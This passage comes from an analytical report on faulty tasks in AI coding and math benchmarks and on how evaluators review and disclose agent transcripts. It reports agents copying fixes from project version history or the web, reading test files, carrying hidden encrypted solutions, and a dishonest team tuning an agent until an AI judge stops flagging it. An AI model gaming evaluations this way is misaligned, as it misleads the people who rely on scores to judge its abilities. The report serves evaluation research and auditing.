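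A later audit showed that at least 82 faulty tasks had got through, which makes it possible to estimate how much each developer missed. The screening left about 539 tasks. If 82 of the 500 selected were faulty, so were about 88 of the 539. Suppose that all 1,160 discarded tasks really were faulty. Then the three readers together missed 88 of 1,248 faulty tasks, or 7%. If they worked independently and each missed a share $m$, then

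$$m^3 = \frac{88}{1248} \approx 0.07, \qquad m \approx 0.41$$

So each developer missed about four faulty tasks in ten. OpenAI thought its filter was probably too strict, and if half of the discarded tasks were sound, each developer missed about half of the faulty ones. These figures are rough, because some faults are harder to see than others and because 82 is a minimum. They still suggest that an organization could miss many faulty tasks if only one person checks each private task. Under the first set of assumptions, a single developer would have left 515 faulty tasks alongside 451 sound ones.

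The developers were also looking mainly for errors that cause false failures. They rated whether the description was too vague and whether the tests rejected valid solutions. If they noticed that a test was easy to game, they could report it only in a free-text box. The fault that users found about a year later produced false passes.

### Fixes in the version history

The environment for each task includes the project's version history, which agents can search for clues as human programmers do. The SWE-bench team had written code to hide everything after the date of the bug, but some later history remained visible. An agent that listed the full history could find the maintainers' fix and copy it, like the third agent in the invoice example. Users discovered this in 2025 and traced it through published transcripts. In one transcript, an agent repairing the testing program pytest noted that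 later versions had fixed the bug and that it should apply the same fix.

Members of the team responded on Hacker News that they had read many transcripts without noticing the loophole, and that they believed only recent models had begun to exploit it. They called it a classic bug and released new environments without the later history.

If the team is right about recent models, earlier transcripts showed no use of the loophole. It was there from the start, but reviewers could have found it only by inspecting the environment. Similarly, when staff review one model's transcripts on private tasks and find no cheating, they learn little about what loopholes the next model will find in the same environment.

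The team also claimed that the fault had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. A reader thought this was probably true, but objected that, according to the team's own notice, it had done only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check existing transcripts. A later review by CAISI at NIST supports the claim. It found only two runs in 2,490 in which an agent read a newer version of the code.

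The transcripts were already public, but people had to download them from cloud storage. The team planned a website where anyone could browse them, with search and AI tools for spotting cheating. Other organizations that run the benchmark have added their own precautions. Epoch AI, a research organization, deletes all history after the original bug report and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

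### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks were causing the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

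They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One set of tests, for example, looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the agent could only guess. The invoice grader that looks for `report.py` has the same fault. Another 26 tasks had tests for extra features. In one, the maintainers had fixed three bugs at once and written tests for all three, but the task described only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

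The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them, and impossible tasks are bound to be common in such a group. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, the share for the whole benchmark is 16.4%. The true share is probably higher, because o3's repeated success on the 362 shows only that their tests accept its solutions, and some of those tests may be too lenient. Academics outside OpenAI, including Yu, Zhu and colleagues in *UTBoost* (2025), had already criticized SWE-bench's hand-written tests.

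An agent that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. The best score was less than three points below that, so faulty tasks could explain much of the slowdown.

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly request. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identifier.

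A pass on an impossible task is a useful sign that something is wrong. Owners of private tasks can look for such passes too, which is a reason to keep a record of broken tasks after removing them from the score.

OpenAI's audit appeared 18 months after the benchmark's release. The tasks were public during that time, and some people had documented faults, but Epoch AI had described the error rate as relatively low. The audit took at least 828 reviews, with six engineers on each of 138 tasks. Few volunteers would do that much work, so even a popular public benchmark may depend on a company or institute to count its errors systematically.

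### SWE-bench Pro: a warning within a day

After its audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Each Pro task includes a list of requirements meant to tell the agent about details the tests check.

The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. It found many tests that barely checked the required function. In one task, the agent had to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the tests came from a version of the project in which "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of", so an agent had to reproduce that error to pass. A commenter later audited the whole public set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, then reported this to the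 benchmark's public repository and got no reply.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, five months after the warning. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents based on OpenAI's Codex then examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish a truly missing requirement from one that a programmer could infer. A researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

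Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If one in ten of those is also broken, the engineers' total rises from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the set. OpenAI could have narrowed this uncertainty by checking a small random sample. If reviewers had read 60 of the 445 tasks and found no faults, the $3/n$ rule would have put the share of faulty tasks among the 445 below about 5%.

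The engineers and the AI-assisted review differed most on lenient tests, which can pass incorrect solutions. The engineers considered these the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. The engineers may have been too strict, since the filter had already flagged every task they saw. But if they were right, the AI-assisted review missed over half of the tasks where lenient tests were the main fault. An organization that relies on AI reviewers to check its private graders could have the same problem.

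The inside and outside audits roughly agree on the share of unsolvable tasks. Leaving out the 9.4% with lenient tests, the engineers found faults in 24.7% of the benchmark, close to the top of the commenter's range. The two audits might still have identified different tasks. Because the tasks are public, anyone with both lists could compare them and use the overlap to estimate how many faulty tasks both audits missed.

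Scores on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 24.7% of tasks with these faults were impossible to pass honestly, the highest legitimate score would be 75.3%, so some agents must have passed faulty tasks. They could have guessed a detail correctly, remembered the original fix, or looked it up.

There is strong evidence that models look up solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, examined transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the benchmark. In 57% of them, the agent found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the version history. Cursor competes with Anthropic, but other companies have also reported copying from the version history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks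 models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding models doing this.

The AI developer Poolside ran into this fault after someone had reported it to the benchmark's public repository in 2025, according to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. A public error report lets other users protect their own runs, but somebody has to repair the benchmark before everyone's scores improve.

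SWE-bench Pro also includes tasks from private code repositories. These tasks can't be looked up on the web, but they probably have many of the same faults in their tests and descriptions as the public tasks, because both sets are collected by a similar automated process. OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks.

### Terminal-Bench 2: the tests were in the agent's files

*Benchmarking Agents on Hard CLI Tasks* describes the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, each of which has its own environment, a human-written solution, and a set of tests. A working solution proves that a task is possible, but an agent may still be able to pass the tests without doing the task. Outside teams also run their own agents and submit the results to a public leaderboard, so a team could give its agent the answers.

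Outside researchers examined the published transcripts and found that one top entry's agent, Pilot, had read the tests in 415 of 429 runs. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, Pilot could read them because its developer, QuantFlow, had uploaded each task's test folder while setting up the agent. QuantFlow said this was an accident caused by the way it had adapted its own testing software. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to submit a new one.

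Pilot read the tests in 97% of its runs, so a reviewer could have found this fault in almost any transcript. It was able to reach the top of a public leaderboard because nobody had read its transcripts closely enough beforehand.

A run in which the agent read the tests may still contain a correct solution. Terminal-Bench can find out how many of Pilot's passes were deserved by doing a new set of runs in which the agent cannot read the tests. METR had to guess the equivalent number for GPT-5.6 Sol.

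Terminal-Bench described two other cases. The program for OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, contained hidden, encrypted solutions. Terminal-Bench removed the agent, and OpenBlock apologized publicly. ForgeCode's agent began each task by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded a solution from the internet into that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those runs to zero.

Entrants must now submit a transcript for every passing run. An AI judge will read all of them, and entrants can challenge its decisions. Terminal-Bench promised to publish the judge so that teams can check their runs before submitting. Publishing it makes the process fairer and lets outsiders look for mistakes, but a dishonest team could adjust its agent until the judge no longer flags it. The judge may also miss an agent like OB-1, because a solution stored inside the program could look like ordinary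 good work in the transcript. Terminal-Bench still relies on its users to report such cases.

These entries are little help in estimating the number of faults in a private suite, because METR and UK AISI run the agents themselves and a developer doesn't normally have the test files to upload. But the entries do show the value of giving both sides the transcript. A team that thinks the judge has misunderstood its agent can point to the relevant commands, and other users can check whether the team is right.

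### FrontierMath: errors in 42% of a mostly private set

FrontierMath more closely resembles an organization's private task set, although it tests mathematics and isn't strictly an agent benchmark. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems under non-disclosure agreements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. By mid-2025 there were 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch has published only 12 of the 350.

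Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) explains that a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The grader then checks the answer automatically. This avoids many of the problems with software tests, but a correct answer will fail if the stored answer is wrong.

Epoch had other mathematicians check the FrontierMath problems before release. The reference site systems-analysis.ru describes a blind peer review, followed by a second review of 35 problems that found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a consultancy's website, puts the error rate from early human reviews at about one in 20. Counting only the two wrong answers gives a similar rate, but including the missing assumptions makes it eight in 35, or 23%. With such a small sample, the true share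 with either kind of error could have been anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

In 2026 Epoch AI reviewed all 350 FrontierMath problems with help from AI. On May 11 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It believed most of the flags were right, but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. On June 12 it released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set.

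The final number was higher than the first AI count, so either people found errors that the AI review had missed, or the AI review flagged more problems after May. The early human reviews had greatly underestimated the number of errors. The correction came more than 15 months after Epoch completed Tiers 1–3 and almost a year after it completed Tier 4.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" without dividing them into types. The new version changed problem statements as well as answer-checking procedures, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the errors were not all in the stored answers. Epoch could publish at least a count of wrong answers, missing assumptions and faulty checking programs without revealing the problems, which would help other organizations decide what to look for.

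Models' scores rose across the board after the correction and their ranking stayed similar, as one would expect if most of the errors had caused correct answers to fail. A model rarely passes because of a wrong stored answer, since it would have to make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. The errors therefore mainly lowered the maximum score a model could reach. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems, so 57% of the original problems had no known errors. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on the old version (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*), so it may have been close to that maximum. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

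The gain for any one model is harder to determine. Digital Applied gives GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score as 35.4% before the correction and 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. The first figure corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 private ones. If GPT-5.5 gained credit for all 12 corrected problems and lost none of its 17 earlier successes, it would have solved 29 of 41, or 71%. The reported score is slightly higher than that, so different settings or luck probably account for some of the rise.

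Besides Epoch, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, plus 28 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. If errors were spread evenly, more than 100 of the 265 solutions it had belonged to faulty problems. OpenAI had a commercial reason to notice, because its models were losing points. Yet Epoch attributes the correction to its own audit and doesn't credit OpenAI with reporting errors, so sharing private tasks with one outside company evidently did not lead to an early correction.

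### How far the comparison goes

| Benchmark | Check before release | Public tasks | Who counted the errors | Known faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Three developers read each task | All 500 | OpenAI, after 18 months | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | Makers added lists of requirements | 731 | An outside commenter and OpenAI | About 30% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians reviewed problems blind | 12 of 350 | Epoch AI, after about a year | 42% |

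The table does not show that private sets contain more errors than public ones. Epoch reviewed all of FrontierMath, but OpenAI's engineers reviewed only 28% of SWE-bench Verified and 39% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. A full audit would probably raise both SWE-bench figures. Errors also affect the two kinds of task differently, since one slip can make the answer to a mathematics problem wrong, while a flawed software test may still accept most correct solutions.

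As a rough guide, an organization that has checked its tasks once might expect between a sixth and two fifths of them to have faults. METR removed or redefined about a third of the original tasks in its private suite, which fits this range. But the range could be too high for a typical benchmark. People usually conduct large audits when scores look wrong or a test has become influential, so benchmarks with published error rates may be worse than those nobody has audited. The range could also be too low, because every audit misses some faults.

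The same selection affects which faults people find. OpenAI started from tasks that o3 failed, which is a good way to find impossible tasks but not lenient tests. Researchers also have more reason to examine a leaderboard's top entry than its twentieth. Public access lets people start from different suspicions, though it doesn't remove these biases. The LessWrong writer chose SWE-bench Pro tasks at random and found that lenient tests were the most common fault, whereas OpenAI's engineers considered them the main fault in just over a quarter of the tasks they judged broken.

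Public access works best when a benchmark's owner has a way to use error reports. *Every benchmark is broken*, another LessWrong post, describes how Codeforces, a website for programming contests, does this. Competitors can submit inputs that make another person's apparently correct program fail, and Codeforces adds each successful input to the final tests. The post also describes a benchmark whose makers praised this system but published a different set of tests, which let some incorrect solutions pass. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, users had reported both the version-history fault and the unsolvable tasks, and either report could have prompted a repair before OpenAI's audit.

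Publishing tasks lets people report bad tests, but it also lets agents find the solutions. OpenAI concluded from its February audit that developers should invest in privately written benchmarks such as GDPval, for which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. This approach makes solutions harder to find and avoids rigid automatic tests, but it also prevents outside audits like the one a LessWrong writer did of SWE-bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it.

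## What organizations publish about their reviews

When an organization keeps its tasks private, outsiders can judge its reviews only by what it publishes about them. It could publish most of what they need, a few numbers and rules, without revealing anything about the tasks.

### Nine things a reader needs to know

Readers need to know how many runs the organization read and how it chose them, with separate counts for flagged runs and randomly chosen unflagged ones.

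It also matters who read the runs. Someone who wrote a task will recognize a departure from the intended solution but may overlook an ambiguity in the instructions. If an AI model read the runs, the organization should name it, because models acting as graders sometimes favor their own outputs or those of similar models (Dubois et al.).

For subjective judgments, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human readers, a measure of how often they agree, and ideally not telling them what the AI reviewer found. The raw share of agreement can mislead when cheating is rare. Suppose two people read the same 100 transcripts and each marks five as cheating, but only two of those are the same. They agree on 94 of the 100 runs, which sounds impressive. But if each had marked five at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement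 $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The share of flags that people confirmed shows how far to trust the flags that nobody checked. The miss rate on known cases matters most when an organization reports that it found nothing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the purpose of an analysis sets the burden of proof. If an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, people can easily dismiss false alarms, so the evaluator should concentrate on not missing a case. An organization should do the same if it wants to assure readers that no model cheated undetected.

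To interpret the score, a reader needs the rule for re-scoring, the result under other reasonable rules, and the number of tasks the organization repaired or removed. The effect of each repair on the score also helps. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in METR's HCAST suite that caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict confidence intervals in CORE-Bench that caused a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The CORE-Bench figure is far smaller than the 53-point rise Anthropic reported after making several changes at once.

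Some scores are especially sensitive to such errors. Kirgis and colleagues analysed how often agents passed an airline task in τ-bench in all five attempts, and found that task errors and ambiguities had caused this rate to be underestimated by nearly 50%. Even a grader that wrongly fails only one correct run in ten, at random, cuts the five-out-of-five rate by 41% ($1 - 0.9^5$).

Finally, readers need to know who could have blocked or changed the publication. For example, OpenAI had an approval clause for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

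### What four organizations have disclosed

The table shows which of these items each organization has published about its best-documented reviews. METR's entries are based mainly on its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its later reports. CAISI's entries are based on the 2025 search for cheating, and UK AISI's on the July 2026 study with its assurance about published scores. Anthropic's are based on the 2026 searches for security incidents, the guide to evaluations and the announcements about outside evaluators. "Given" means that the organization published the figure or rule, and "partly" means that it published only part of it or described the practice without the figure.

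| Item | METR | CAISI | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs read, and how chosen | Partly: all flagged runs, no count of others | Partly: all reported successes, no count of others | Partly: count for the AI monitor, none for people | Partly: count for the AI reviewer, none for people |
| Who read them | Given: GPT-5, then several people | Partly: three AI reviewers, then staff | Partly: unnamed AI monitor and staff | Partly: Claude, little about people |
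| How often readers agreed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Flags confirmed | Given: 14 of 27 | Partly: confirmed cases, no total of flags | Absent | Partly: confirmed incidents, no total of flags |
| Miss rate on known cases | Given: 5% | Absent | Partly: tested, no figure | Partly: found the four known incidents |
| Rule for re-scoring | Given: clear hacks count as failures | Partly: two options | Absent | Absent |
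| Result under other rules | Given | Absent | Absent | Partly: one score before and after repairs |
| Tasks repaired or removed | Given: counts, no types of fault | Partly: examples, no count | Partly: one example | Partly: share of training environments |
| Who could veto publication | Given: terms with developers | Absent | Absent | Partly: terms for outside evaluators |

None of the four organizations reports how often its readers agree or how many unflagged runs people read. Secrecy can't explain these omissions. Staff of METR, CAISI and UK AISI helped write the guide by Dubois and colleagues, which recommends measuring agreement and sampling unflagged runs. The organizations may not have measured these things, or may have done so only informally.

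METR has disclosed much more than the others, but its figures are spread across separate reports. The page where METR posts each new time horizon describes the review procedure but doesn't give a confirmation rate or miss rate for any model.

Anthropic's column looks better than it should, because five of its seven partial disclosures hardly help a reader judge a capability score on private tasks. Four of these come from searches for security incidents, and the fifth concerns training environments. The gaps in CAISI's column are easier to excuse than those in UK AISI's, because CAISI was looking for examples of cheating so that it could repair its evaluations, whereas UK AISI relies on manual review to support every capability score it publishes.

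### CAISI's advice for evaluators who cannot share transcripts

CAISI advises evaluators to share their transcripts if they can, because outsiders can then look for cheating and confirm that everyone ran a test under the same conditions. It suggests that evaluators who want to keep part of their test set secret release data on a representative subset of tasks. If secrecy rules out sharing any transcripts, evaluators can still publish their configurations and explain how they reviewed the runs.

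Publishing a subset of the tasks can be quite informative. Suppose the owner of 200 private tasks releases 20 at random, with all their transcripts, and outsiders find that three are faulty. With 95% confidence, the share of faulty tasks in the suite is between about 3% and 38%. This range is wide, but the owner did not choose the reviewers, and they may find kinds of faults that staff can then look for in the other 180 tasks. The owner gives up a tenth of the suite, however, because later models may train on the released tasks.

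The owner has to pick the 20 tasks at random, preferably before anyone reviews them. An owner who released only well-tested tasks would make the suite look better than it is. METR's release of MALT transcripts does not meet this standard, because it covers only tasks that were already public.

Outsiders learn less from configurations, but can use them to rule out some faults. If agents had no internet access, for example, they could not have looked up solutions online. An outsider who learns that they had access knows to ask how the evaluator checked for copied answers. A description of the review method is harder to use because outsiders cannot tell how well the staff carried it out.

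### Checklists and rules

Zhu and colleagues wrote their Agentic Benchmark Checklist mainly for people who build benchmarks. It recommends inspecting outliers in pilot runs, such as easy tasks that agents consistently fail.

Zhu and colleagues call for evidence of a language-model grader's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, used such a grader that had not been tested in this way. It also used a text-matching check that an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. Together, these faults inflated scores by 1.4–5.2%.

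The checklist's section on reporting is the most relevant to private suites. If benchmark makers cannot remove a flaw, they should document what they did about it and give evidence, including numbers, of its effect on the results. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the effect from a sample when resources are short. They assessed ten open-source benchmarks. The makers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in design or implementation, and no benchmark met every reporting item. The owner of a private suite cannot meet the items on publishing the tasks and the grading software, but can still meet those on flaws.

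*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed with 23 experts, for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A developer following STREAM describes how it controlled the quality of its grading criteria and how often human graders agreed. No column of the table above includes that agreement rate. If a model did the grading, the developer identifies it and states whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models. A developer could satisfy this last item, as the summary checklist words it, without publishing an error rate.

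STREAM covers the grading of answers, but its summary checklist has no item on reading transcripts for reward hacking. This omission matters less for the question-and-answer tests common in chemical and biological evaluations than it would for long agent tasks. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the extended version would need an item on reading transcripts.

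The main guidance from 2026 for third-party evaluators is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has nine countries and the European Union as members. The guidance formally excludes agent evaluations but notes that many of the practices apply to them too.

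NAAIMES advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs or anomalous outputs, and to categorize the faults they find. It also advises them to check AI reviewers against human labels on a representative sample. When evaluators find a fault, it recommends that they document it, consider rerunning the affected part of the evaluation, and record any changes. Focusing on failed runs will mostly reveal false failures. To address false passes, NAAIMES recommends taking precautions such as blocking unnecessary internet access, and using AI reviewers to scan transcripts for cheating.

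NAAIMES also wants evaluators to keep records of an AI grader's judgments as well as the tested model's work. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that logs should include what the grader received, its rubric and its decision. In the invoice example, the agent's transcript shows only that it saved a script as `totals.py`. The grader's log would show that it had looked for `report.py`, so a reviewer could identify the false failure at once.

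These are good practices for conducting a review, but NAAIMES does not recommend that evaluators publish how many transcripts they read or how many flags they confirmed. An evaluator could follow its advice on transcripts closely and still publish little more than a score.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses grader error less directly. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Kirgis and colleagues define internal validity as scores accurately reflecting the capability being tested, and they list reward hacking and grading errors as threats to it. Under that definition, a developer that uses private tasks must be able to show that its grades are sound. The requirement, as NAAIMES summarizes it, does not specify how many transcripts the developer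 would have to read to do so.

### A disclosure for an invented suite

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 200 private tasks. It could cover all nine items in a few lines:

| What the evaluator publishes | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|
| "We ran the model six times on each of 200 private tasks. The grader passed 700 of the 1,200 runs." | The raw score is 58.3%. |
| "An AI reviewer, based on another developer's model, read all 700 passes and flagged 60. Two engineers read every flagged run and agreed on 54. A third decided the rest. We confirmed 40 false passes." | A third of the flags were false alarms. The six disputed runs could change the score by at most half a percentage point. |
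| "The engineers also read a random 300 of the 640 unflagged passes and found no false pass." | At most about 1% of the unflagged passes are false, if the engineers recognize every false pass. |
| "In tests on known false passes, the AI reviewer caught 45 of 50 and the engineers caught 34 of 40." | The AI reviewer probably missed about four false passes in this evaluation. The engineers also miss some, so the limit should be higher than 1%. |
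| "We count false passes as failures, which gives a score of 55.0%. Discarding them gives 56.9%, and counting them as successes gives 58.3%." | The choice of rule changes the score by up to 3.3 points. |
| "Before these runs, we repaired four tasks and removed two others." | Staff found faults in 3% of the original 202 tasks. This is low compared with audited public benchmarks, so more faults may remain. |
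| "The model's developer could ask us to remove confidential facts but could not change our findings." | The developer could not have blocked an unfavorable result. |

The limit of about 1% comes from the $3/n$ rule and equals roughly six of the 640 unflagged passes, or half a percentage point of the score. An exact calculation lowers the limit slightly, to four runs, because the engineers read almost half of the 640.

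The limit also depends on how often the engineers recognize a false pass. They recognized 85% of the 40 known cases, which raises the limit to $3/(0.85 \times 300)$, or about 1.2%. Forty cases are too few to measure this rate precisely, and if the true rate is only 70%, the limit is 1.4%. These adjustments are small, but they are valid only if any false passes in the private suite resemble the known ones.

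An outsider can also see that nobody read the 500 failed runs, so the 55.0% could be too low by an unknown amount.

### What disclosure can give away

This disclosure reveals almost nothing about the tasks. Most of the work it requires is reading transcripts. At 40 minutes per transcript, the random sample takes one person 200 hours, or five weeks. NAAIMES acknowledges that evaluators with few resources will have to set priorities, but doesn't specify which of its practices should come first.

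Secrecy is harder to maintain when an organization describes the hacks themselves. CAISI (2025) encourages evaluators to share the cheating they find so that others can improve their benchmarks. In the invoice example, an evaluator could report that an agent passed by storing the expected totals of six invoices, and other evaluators could then check their graders for the same weakness. But the report would also disclose the subject of the task and that the grader uses six fixed invoices. A later model trained on the report might recognize the task and pass it with a lookup table. Testing a hidden seventh invoice would defeat the lookup table, but it would not make the task secret again. If the suite contained similar tasks, the report might reveal those too.

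Organizations can reveal less about their private tasks by reporting hacks in broad categories, although even a category can identify a task if the suite has only one task of that kind. They can also wait until they retire a task to describe its faults in full. METR could do this for the 15 tasks it removed in January 2026, unless the descriptions would expose similar tasks that it still uses.

Delaying publication doesn't make dangerous material safe to release, since instructions for a cyberattack remain hazardous after an evaluator stops using them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for "selective disclosure", meaning maximum transparency with an exception for such details. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators would withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on cyberattacks or on chemical and biological hazards, to prevent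 misuse and contamination. That would justify withholding the transcripts of such tests, but not the number of transcripts that people read.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details are too sensitive to publish, developers give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in their report. Readers would learn very little about the grades from a statement that only confirmed the third party had received the details. They would have the results of a second review if the third party reread 100 random passes and reported how many grades it disagreed with.
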